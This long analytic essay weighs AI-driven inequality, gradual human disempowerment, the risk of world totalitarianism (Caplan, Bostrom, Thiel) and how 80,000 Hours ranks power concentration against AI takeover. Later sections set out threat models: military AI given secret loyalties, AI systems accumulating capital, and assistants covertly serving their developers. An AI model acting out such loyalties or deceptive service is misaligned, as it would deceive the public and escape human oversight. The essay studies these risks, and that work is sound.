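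If the decline in labour's share is real, recent AI probably caused little of it. People who see a decline say it began 20 or 30 years ago, well before companies could hand office work to AI agents. Monopoly profits and rising rents can also reduce labour's share. To attribute a new fall to AI, economists would need to show that it was larger in the industries that had automated most, and that labour's share in those industries wasn't already following a different trend.

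A stable labour share wouldn't refute Trammell and Patel either. Their mechanism starts only when machines no longer need workers, so labour's share could remain near 60% for years and then drop. Trammell suggests looking at whole supply chains, because a factory without workers still uses machines that people designed and built. On this measure, capital's share in American computers and electronics has stayed at about 50%. A capital share approaching 100% for some product would be much better evidence of full automation than a small change in the national figure.

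Patel says that Nvidia's H100 AI chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available. Demand for computing has apparently grown faster than supply. We'd expect this if capital kept finding valuable new uses, but we can't tell from a few years of prices for one chip how long that will last.

### Gradual disempowerment

Low wages alone wouldn't make inequality permanent if people could still vote for redistribution. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose this protection too. People influence society explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies, governments and cultures can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence matters more, though people rarely notice it because they have never lived without it.

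Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. A company that has humans make its decisions may lose business to one that uses faster, cheaper AI systems. As AI does more of the work, less income goes to households, and companies have less reason to make what people want. People could at first become richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

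Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. This dependence has given even autocrats a reason to educate their people, and Kulveit and colleagues think it helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. States that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that relied on the profits of AI companies could be similarly unresponsive, and it could also use AI to replace police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

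Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that destroyed everyone who held it would die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could spread because AI systems readily pass it on, even if it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an unstable character called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later AI models, and users found that a few lines of text could get some of those models to imitate it.

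These changes can reinforce one another. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs, it solves part of the economic problem, but citizens then depend on the government more than it depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits lobbying for more automation.

Kulveit and colleagues count the end point as an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose the ability to decide its own future, even if people lived as comfortably as they do now. Humanity could also go extinct, since keeping people alive takes resources that an economy with no need for them might use for something else. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

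The argument about the state has the best historical support, but that support is limited. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. But Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, so its experience doesn't show what would happen in a country that needed neither. It does suggest that once a government has stopped needing its citizens, keeping good institutions is easier than creating them.

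### Who could keep human influence alive

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. A government could ban some uses of AI, or public resistance could slow its adoption. This is a fair objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but people would have to intervene before they lose the power to do so.

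Another objection is that owners will remain in charge of AI systems that obey them. Obedient systems should help owners who want to keep control, but some owners may prefer to give it away. A billionaire could leave a fortune to a foundation run entirely by AI and forbid any human to change its aims, because humans might be less reliable guardians. People would then have lost that wealth for good, even though the AI was following its instructions. Obedient AI also doesn't help people who own none of it. AI systems that looked after humanity as a whole might prevent disempowerment, but alignment with each owner's wishes doesn't guarantee this.

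Owners could also lose control against their will. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said that AI systems would probably end up with most capital themselves, because they would know better than humans which new companies and technologies were worth buying. English aristocrats similarly lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth. Kulveit's prediction, which leaves humans owning almost nothing, is incompatible with Trammell and Patel's prediction that the heirs of today's rich would own nearly everything. Most people would end up without wealth or influence in either case.

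Voters are the more important safeguard for people without capital. A democratic state could tax or own AI companies instead of relying on anyone's generosity. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, and that redistribution might become easier because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. They suggest people could keep some real power through their ability to cause destruction, even after they were no longer needed for production.

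Kulveit finds this unconvincing, with good reason. A biological weapon threatens other people more than it threatens a government that runs on computers. If citizens' main source of power were the ability to cause disasters, the government would also have a strong reason to watch them closely or reduce their numbers. Votes are a better basis for influence, but only if the people and machines that enforce the law keep obeying elected governments.

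Carvalho worries most about the people who control AI. In his scenario, a few AI companies in the United States and China supply much of the world's cognitive labour and absorb other industries. Governments protect them for national security, and the companies become powerful enough to punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. Elites no longer need ordinary people as workers, customers or soldiers, so they have no incentive to pay for public education or a basic income. Other people may stop learning skills because they expect AI to outcompete them, which makes them even easier to replace.

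Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and the first part depends on AI remaining expensive to develop and hard to copy. If cheap rivals can catch up with the leading companies, those companies will have less control over other industries. But competition wouldn't restore anyone's wages, so Carvalho's other two concerns would remain. In his scenario, the elites could acquire power legally, through contracts, subsidies and ordinary purchases.

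### Whether voters will act in time

Voters may turn against inequality while they can still do something about it. In the past, they could tolerate large fortunes if growth also brought them jobs and higher wages. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that growth without jobs would make them furious at being shut out of a booming economy, and that they might stop the boom from happening. Sharing the gains already has some support. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a poll in which 55% agreed that technology companies shouldn't make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, nearly twice as many as preferred to leave profits to the free market.

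How voters react to job losses may depend on how quickly they happen. Imas told Patel that a rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points can become a national emergency if it happens quickly, as in the COVID pandemic, when governments spent heavily to support people. A slow decline might be worse for workers. American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate their operators' jobs. Many operators found other work, but at lower pay. If AI has the same effect across the economy, unemployment might never rise enough to cause an emergency, even as workers lose their bargaining power.

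Even an angry majority could fail to agree on a remedy or elect people able to carry it out. But while companies and governments still need workers, the public can back its votes by striking or refusing to cooperate. If people wait until machines have replaced them, they may need the consent of whoever owns or controls the machines to reduce inequality. Inequality is therefore easiest to reverse before full automation, and it could become permanent even if nobody plans it.

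## The argument that a world dictatorship is the greater danger

A global tax on capital, a worldwide cap on fortunes and international limits on dangerous AI research would all require governments to act together. Some writers fear this cooperation more than the dangers it would address. Governments that get used to acting together might eventually merge, and if the resulting world government became a tyranny, its people would have nowhere to flee and no outside power to help them.

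The economist Bryan Caplan makes this case in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

### Why totalitarian states have ended

Caplan uses "totalitarian" to mean a regime that tries to remake human behaviour. This requires an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the armed forces and the economy. He doesn't count ordinary authoritarian governments, which have often lasted a long time, as totalitarian. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

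The main totalitarian regimes didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and could probably have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals, who wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments were very secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good, so misery alone doesn't seem to bring such regimes down.

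Caplan thinks totalitarian rule weakens when power passes to a new leader. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and let the party call Stalin a tyrant. By 1985 the party could hardly find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose modest reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands within a few years of Mao's death. In each case the state could have continued the old policies, but the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing the lives and wealth they required.

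They had lost faith partly because they could see how other people lived. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and freer countries were plainly richer and happier. A regime can keep this knowledge from its future leaders by isolating itself, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas. Eventually it falls so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan, who previewed the chapter on Econlib (2005), calls this the "totalitarian dilemma". A regime needs loyal successors, but it has to expose them to demoralising influences to keep up with its rivals.

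The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits, because the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. North Korea is also an awkward case, since the Kim family has handed down power twice despite having a much richer and freer country next door. Caplan accepts that an isolated regime could last a few generations, so North Korea doesn't refute him, but the dilemma may take a very long time to bring down a regime.

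### What would let one last

A world government would remove the dilemma. Officials would have no freer country to envy, and the regime could stagnate without falling behind other countries. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, as long as none of them liberalised.

New technology could solve the succession problem. Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would add little, since after Stalin the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees the main threat to the regime as secret sceptics who rise through the party. Brain scans might expose them, and genetic tests might exclude anyone prone to independent thought. Drugs or genetic engineering might make the whole population docile, so the regime would need less violence. Extending the leader's life would be simpler still. Caplan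 thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak condition.

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. The European Union shows that old enemies can give up much of their sovereignty without a war, and a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of domestic policy. Movements that demand great sacrifices to avert a grave danger add to the risk of dictatorship. Caplan therefore warns that uniting countries against threats to humanity may itself be the greater threat.

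In a footnote, Caplan answers two points raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replies that such a government would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, and that no free country would then remain as a safety valve. Bostrom also thought that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subdue the rest. Caplan finds this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly.

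That second answer looks less safe than it did in 2008. Rivals still copy one another's AI systems within months, but a lead of a few months might be enough if AI capable of overthrowing a government arrives as soon as Paul Christiano fears.

History gives some reason to doubt that any state could last a thousand years. On average, the states in Luke Kemp's catalogue lasted about a third as long, and the largest ones even less. But neighbours conquered many past states, and a world government would have no neighbours. It would still have to survive civil wars and breakaway provinces, and Caplan says little about these.

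### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. He also says how his estimate would change under four conditions:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
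| The same technology arrives, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan offers these numbers to clarify the debate and admits that they involve guesswork. On his figures, the choice between the two policies on genetic screening changes the risk by a factor of about three, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250. Political unification therefore affects the risk far more than this technology does.

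The numbers also imply how likely he thinks unification is. The overall 5% has to be an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that any outcome with more than one country carries a risk of 0.1%, and let p be the chance that the number of countries falls to one. Then

25% × p + 0.1% × (1 − p) = 5%

which makes p about 20%. If some of the other outcomes are riskier than 0.1%, p must be lower. Yet Caplan writes elsewhere in the chapter that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least a 50% chance, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%. He may have been using "world government" for something looser than a single country. Otherwise, either the 5% is too low or the 25% is too high.

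A single world government raises Caplan's estimate from 5% to 25%. To be worth creating, it would therefore have to cut the risk of equally bad catastrophes by at least 20 percentage points over the same period. The 20-point figure is slightly too low, because the 5% already includes futures in which countries merge. Compared with a world where the number of countries doesn't fall, the increase is 24.9 points.

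The worse the tyranny would be, the more extinction risk a world government would have to remove to be worth accepting. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but his 25% estimate also covers regimes that end after a thousand years, from which people could recover. Someone who considers such a regime half as bad as extinction should accept world government if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 10 percentage points.

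Caplan was not very alarmed. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over this scenario, and that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause. So his warning about unification rests partly on his not taking the other threats very seriously, including AI, which could do very little in 2008.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Someone who thinks the other threats are large can accept most of Caplan's reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (both beneficial and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

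Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the research.

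The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
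- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be mass murderers might reduce the danger from technologies like the easy bomb by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next one will be, and a single attacker might be enough. Banning all research isn't realistic. The two remaining ways to protect civilisation against black balls in general are extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

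Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, and with any state that refused to monitor its citizens even though one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions.

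Bostrom doesn't recommend building surveillance or global governance, and he doesn't say whether their benefits outweigh their dangers. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Caplan makes much the same point about freer rivals.

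Bostrom favours narrower measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need their own machine. Some laboratories could check their employees' backgrounds. Funders could speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.

Bostrom also argues that if people wait for a disaster before building a surveillance system, they will build it in a panic, a point Caplan's comparison leaves out. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A system designed in calmer times could require several independent bodies to approve its use, and might therefore reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. This is a good reason not to assume that inaction protects freedom. But Bostrom also calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and nobody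 has shown that such safeguards would hold against a government determined to remove them.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and points to the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. Even if the hypothesis is true, Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15% of people, is far below extinction. If a thousand-year tyranny is as bad as the death of everyone alive, and an event killing 15% of people is 15% as bad, then preventing one such event that was otherwise certain would be worth 15 percentage points of extinction risk. That is less than the 20 points that unification adds to the risk of tyranny on Caplan's figures. To make up for the added risk, a world government would have to prevent several such events, or something much worse.

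### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that AI with the wrong aims would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10. His estimate was about 1 in 50 for a group of other human-made risks that includes lasting dystopias, and 1 in 6 for all existential risks combined.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites both Ord and Caplan, and the organisation has since made its own estimate. Ord's and Caplan's figures are hard to compare because Ord looks a hundred years ahead and counts only permanent losses. Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% would be about 0.5% a century. Ord didn't give a separate figure for dystopias, so his could be higher or lower than that. They disagree mainly about AI. Tyranny is probably not the greater threat if AI has a 10% chance of ending or ruining humanity's future this century,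 but it could be if that chance is negligible, as Caplan seems to have thought.

Even on Ord's figures, world government isn't clearly worth the risk. If it removed every existential risk he lists for this century, the gain would be about 17 percentage points, less than the 20 points of risk that Caplan estimates it would add. But Caplan's estimate covers a much longer period, so the benefits should be counted over that period too. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have an 84% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and a world government that cut that chance by a quarter would roughly offset the risk it added. Assuming a constant risk is probably too gloomy, because much of the danger from AI comes with its arrival and needn't return every century.

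### Thiel's argument about fear

Peter Thiel has brought a version of this argument to a much larger audience. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a surveillance and data-analysis company, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In January 2023 he gave a speech opening the bicentennial year of the Oxford Union, a student debating society. WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning* describes the speech as a defence of classical liberalism, concerned mainly with the lack of technological progress. Thiel also attacked people who study existential risk, one of whom replied in *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023). A post recommending the speech, *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation, Nuclear weapons*, warns that he "grossly misquoted" Bostrom's paper.

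Thiel explained himself more fully in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. He speaks of the Antichrist, the final world tyrant of Christian prophecy, but says the word can also mean a type of ruler or a system. Two novels from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, describe a charming leader who takes over the world. Thiel complains that neither explains why people submit, beyond some hypnotic speeches. He thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation, because people who believe that humanity is about to destroy itself will give up their freedom to a totalitarian world state that promises peace and safety.

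Thiel applies this to AI. He says that if safety requires stopping everyone from programming a dangerous system, someone has to monitor every keystroke in the world. A government able to do that would have no outside check, and nobody could escape it by moving. He also expects a society without growth to become more autocratic, because people fight harder over a fixed amount of wealth. So in his view, strict limits on technology threaten freedom even before anyone builds a world state.

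The claim about fear is plausible, because frightened people do accept restrictions they would otherwise resist. Bostrom's own example of a public that approves of jailing innocent people depends on this. But the claim could be true whether or not the fear is justified. A ruler could exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, and a real danger would still need a response.

Thiel's reason for ranking tyranny first is weaker. He says people should worry about both dangers, but much more about world government, because everyone already talks about Armageddon and nobody worries about the Antichrist. But a neglected danger can still be small. People may also pay little attention to world government because it isn't close. Caplan thought nationalism ruled it out for the time being.

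Thiel also presents Bostrom as more extreme than he is. Thiel correctly says that Bostrom's general solution is effective world government with extremely effective policing, but he adds that it includes forcing people to hold less diverse views. Bostrom does consider changing people's motives, but judges that this would be difficult and at best a partial protection. Thiel does not mention that Bostrom leaves the overall question open. Thiel himself proposes looking for a third way between catastrophe and tyranny, which he describes mainly as asking harder questions.

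### From the lectures to the dispute with Leo XIV

Thiel gave four off-the-record lectures on the subject in San Francisco between 16 September and 6 October 2025 (Colsy, 2026, *Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures*). The Antichrist he describes claims to be a protector and promises to end technological risk (Fortune, 2026). In Thiel's account, climate activists and AI safety researchers such as Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*). He thinks they mean well but help to build the treaties and agencies that a tyrant would need.

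Thiel has also published two essays with Sam Wolfe in First Things, and neither makes much of a case against AI regulation. *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) interprets Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a story about an island run by scientists, as a veiled account of the Antichrist. In this reading, he conquers the world with advanced ships and aircraft, so his power comes from technology rather than from limits on it. *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times, and suggests that he saw the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought world peace through an ethic that all religions could share. This essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, although Lichtenberg treats it as an attack on technology regulators.

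Thiel attacked AI regulation directly at the Aspen Ideas Festival in July 2026. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he said that Pope Leo XIV was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because the pope's calls to regulate AI would slow the United States and help China. Leo had issued a major document on the moral limits of AI on 25 May, according to IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'*.

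Leo has since asked for institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles for AI into practice. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026) reports that he told AI scientists in October that many of these principles are already known but the institutions are lacking. He also wants decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. Asking for international institutions is far from asking for a world state, and human oversight would make a dictatorship harder to run, because human soldiers and police can refuse orders.

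### Whether regulation leads to world government

The most direct reply to Thiel is that a limited treaty isn't a world government. Bostrom's paper gives two examples: the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaties that helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. The countries that signed these agreements remained separate countries.

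Caplan worries that one international agency will lead to another until the member states have merged. The European Union shows that states can partly merge this way, but an agency need not lead to any merger. By Caplan's figures, an AI treaty that raised the chance of a single world government by one percentage point would add about a quarter of a point to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. On Ord's estimate that the risk from AI is 10%, such a treaty would be worth signing if it cut that risk to below 9.75%. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a thousand should reject the treaty, because even eliminating that risk would reduce the danger by only a tenth of a point.

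A treaty could also be too weak to work, and a stronger one might have to be intrusive. How intrusive depends on what it takes to build dangerous AI. As long as that requires enormous data centres, inspectors can look for buildings, much as they look for uranium enrichment plants. If anyone could build it on a laptop, Thiel's warning about keystrokes would be much closer to the truth. Thiel recommends that countries send sceptics to negotiate trade treaties, so that someone fights over every detail. The same advice would suit an AI treaty, which might then limit the inspectors' powers and include a right to withdraw.

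### Thiel's interest in the outcome

Critics point out that the people Thiel warns about are the ones who might regulate his investments. Lichtenberg notes that Palantir and the AI companies close to Thiel benefit from light regulation, and that calling regulators servants of the Antichrist makes it impossible to discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* says that Thiel has promoted a paranoid fear of world government while expanding the role of private intelligence companies within states. In Thiel's defense, WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* suggests that Christians who oppose Donald Trump may be biased against Thiel because he endorsed Trump early.

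As with the AI executives in 2023, Thiel's financial interest doesn't settle whether the argument is right, and Caplan made its main points years earlier as an academic economist. Thiel's interest matters more when he moves from warning about world government in general to opposing particular rules, because his investments would benefit from that opposition and he offers the least evidence for it.

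### AI as the means of control

The strongest objection to Thiel's position is that AI could provide the means of control by itself. Human officers could never watch eight billion people, and Bostrom's panopticon is affordable only because AI does most of the watching. Thiel fears a state that would monitor every keystroke to stop dangerous AI, but a state could use AI for such surveillance even if no one had regulated the technology.

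AI could also weaken both limits Caplan found in history. A ruler could have it read everything senior officials write and say, which might expose the secret sceptics that earlier regimes missed. If AI could do its research, an isolated regime might no longer need to borrow foreign ideas, so it could shut out the free world without falling behind. Totalitarianism might then last in one country without any world government, and Caplan's 0.1% estimate for a world that stays divided would be much less reassuring, because it covers only a global regime.

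Caplan's general advice on dangerous technology was to combine freedom for individuals with "heavy scrutiny for government". Applied to AI, this advice would leave most private uses alone and strictly limit how police forces, armies and intelligence agencies may use it. A single country could pass such limits without giving up any sovereignty, and they would restrict some of Palantir's government work.

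## How 80,000 Hours ranked totalitarianism, power concentration and AI takeover

A dictatorship that relied on AI could count as either a political danger or an AI danger, and 80,000 Hours has classified it both ways. In 2024 it ranked lasting totalitarianism below AI takeover. A year later it put the use of AI to seize power near the top of its list, and it now describes that risk and AI takeover as nearly tied. Each time it explained its ranking using the same three criteria, so we can see what changed.

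In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), the non-profit 80,000 Hours says it wants to know what someone should do "on the margin", meaning given how the rest of society already spends its resources. To judge a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability, it draws mainly on people who work on AI, existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker it consults, has also been its largest funder.

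*Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes the organisation's account of its process. 80,000 Hours surveys experts and advisers "who share our values", and one person gathers opinions and decides the official position. The ranking therefore seems to come from judgement guided by the criteria rather than a formula.

### The 2024 assessment of stable totalitarianism

In his 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism, Stephen Clare assessed the scale of the problem. He thought totalitarianism could ruin humanity's whole future only if a totalitarian regime arose, dominated all or much of the world, and then entrenched itself indefinitely.

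The first is easy to imagine, since V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half of all countries as autocracies. No regime has managed the second, although about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments in the mid-1980s. The third requires solving the problem of succession, and Clare suggested a solution that Caplan hadn't considered. An AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died, using many copies and error-correcting software to keep those aims constant. Clare considered this outcome at least as bad as extinction, so only its low probability kept the problem from scoring among the very largest.

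Clare called stable totalitarianism highly neglected. He knew of nobody who worked entirely on it, and he estimated that research institutes and similar groups spend $10 million to $100 million a year on protecting democratic institutions. One could also count much of NATO countries' military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, because other countries have strong reasons to stop a totalitarian superpower. But Clare thought almost none of these organizations were considering a technological breakthrough that might make one regime permanent.

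Solvability was the weakest point, because totalitarian states have fallen through wars, resistance movements and failed successions, and someone choosing a career can do little about any of these. Clare proposed less direct work, such as making rules for military AI, designing international institutions that a tyrant couldn't easily capture, and developing technologies that help individuals more than governments. 80,000 Hours rated the problem "sometimes recommended", below its "highest priority" group.

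### The 0.3% calculation

Clare estimated the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, makes permanent rule possible;
- a 25% chance that a leader or group then tries to use it for that purpose;
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

25% × 25% × 5% = 0.3125%, or about 0.3%

Doubling any one guess doubles the total. Larger changes matter more:

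| Change to the guesses | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% (about 1 in 320) |
| Technology makes it possible: 90% | 1.1% (about 1 in 90) |
| Someone tries: 90% | 1.1% (about 1 in 90) |
| They succeed: 20% | 1.25% (1 in 80) |
| They succeed: 1% | 0.06% (1 in 1,600) |
| Possible and tried: 90% each | 4% (about 1 in 25) |

The second guess looks too low. If permanent rule became possible and dozens of autocrats could buy or copy the technology, the chance that at least one of them would try is probably higher than one in four. The first guess also looks low by late 2026, at least to anyone who shares Paul Christiano's view of how soon AI could overthrow a government.

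The 5% figure has the least evidence behind it. Clare set it low partly because he expected the rest of the world to resist such a regime. Since the low total depends partly on that resistance, it isn't a reason for people not to resist. The third step also seems to leave out a route that Clare thought might be the most likely, in which a regime entrenches itself in one large country without dominating the others.

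People often complain that multiplying guesses makes the answer look more precise than it is, and Clare's revisions support this. An earlier version of the profile multiplied 10%, 3% and 1% to get about 1 in 30,000. Some readers thought this was far too low, and 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback. The later answer is about a hundred times higher. In August 2024, Clare wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* that the chance was "much less than 1%", which is consistent with both figures.

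If each of the three guesses could reasonably be three times higher or lower, the total could be anywhere from about 1 in 8,600 to 1 in 12, which is too uncertain to support much of a ranking. Still, calling the risk "unlikely" would be just as much of a guess and harder to argue with. Clare invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and those who do can see which step they disagree about.

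### The 10% estimate for AI

In its 2022 profile on AI risk, 80,000 Hours guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. The profile's main author, Benjamin Hilton, counted around 300 people working directly on the problem and about $50 million spent on it in 2020. That made AI about as neglected as the defence of democracy was on Clare's narrower count. The big difference was in the estimated probability, which was 32 times higher for AI.

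However, the two probabilities came from different methods. Hilton relied on other people's estimates, and noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%. At 0.5%, AI would be less than twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as totalitarianism. The estimates also overlap, because a dictatorship that AI had made permanent could count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) reports that 80,000 Hours has since replaced Hilton's profile with one that covers only AI systems seeking power for themselves. The 10% estimate is now mainly useful for explaining the earlier ranking.

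### Why power grabs moved up the list

80,000 Hours first published a profile of AI-enabled power grabs in April 2025. That June, it announced in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that it had placed the problem near the top of its list. It considered the problem urgent partly because AGI might arrive by 2030, and said that AI's progress had revealed dangers other than misaligned systems, such as AI systems that might appear to serve the public while secretly serving whoever had trained them. Because so few people were working on power grabs, 80,000 Hours thought the problem might deserve more people's attention than AI takeover. It also warned that the problem might turn out to be less pressing once more people had studied it.

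The new profile replaced stable totalitarianism on the list, and the change of subject explains part of the rise. Clare's calculation covered only totalitarian rule that lasted indefinitely. The newer profile covers a small group making all the important decisions, whether or not they run a police state, and a broader outcome is at least as likely as a narrower one. The profile also focuses on AI as the means, so fewer people count as already working on the problem. Both changes favour a higher ranking. The rise doesn't show that 80,000 Hours had found new evidence against the 0.3% estimate.

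### Three routes to extreme power concentration

Rose Hadshar wrote the current version of the profile, which 80,000 Hours updated in October 2025. It describes three ways power could become that concentrated.

The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to take over an existing institution. Small groups have staged coups before. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But these groups needed much larger forces to stand aside, and mature democracies have almost never had coups. Military AI could remove the need for anyone's consent. Developers might train it to obey a head of state instead of the law. Someone might give it a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to later systems it helped build. Hackers might also seize control of many systems at once. A group with far better AI than everyone else might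 outmanoeuvre a government by persuasion and strategy, or secretly build its own army.

Taking over one government still wouldn't give anyone control of the world. Economic forces might concentrate power further, because a company or country could become rich enough to ignore everyone else. Suppose a country with half of world output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After about 20 years it would have 99% of world output. To do this, it would have to stop its technology from spreading, give up much of its foreign trade and avoid splitting into rival factions. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output, so this route seems to require a large lead in AI first. Economic forces could also concentrate power if someone claimed resources in space early, or if a government no longer needed its citizens' work and so lost its reason to serve them.

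The third route is epistemic interference, or weakening people's ability to understand what is happening and act together against it. Companies could hide what their best systems can do, or build AI assistants that favour the company's interests. In a hypothetical scenario from the profile, a US president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council's economic models predict collapse if the merger fails, but the council relies on AI from one of the companies. When citizens ask their own AI assistants, most of which come from the same two companies, the assistants defend the merger. The companies end up controlling the country's decisions without a coup.

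In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar suggests that epistemic interference may have an early point of no return, because people who can't tell what is happening will probably lose every other contest too. She also found surprisingly little research on how it would work in practice. It may be the most important of the three routes, though nobody has shown this.

### The verdict on each criterion

The three profiles give rather different kinds of evidence:

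| Criterion | AI catastrophe (2022) | Stable totalitarianism (2024) | Extreme power concentration (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
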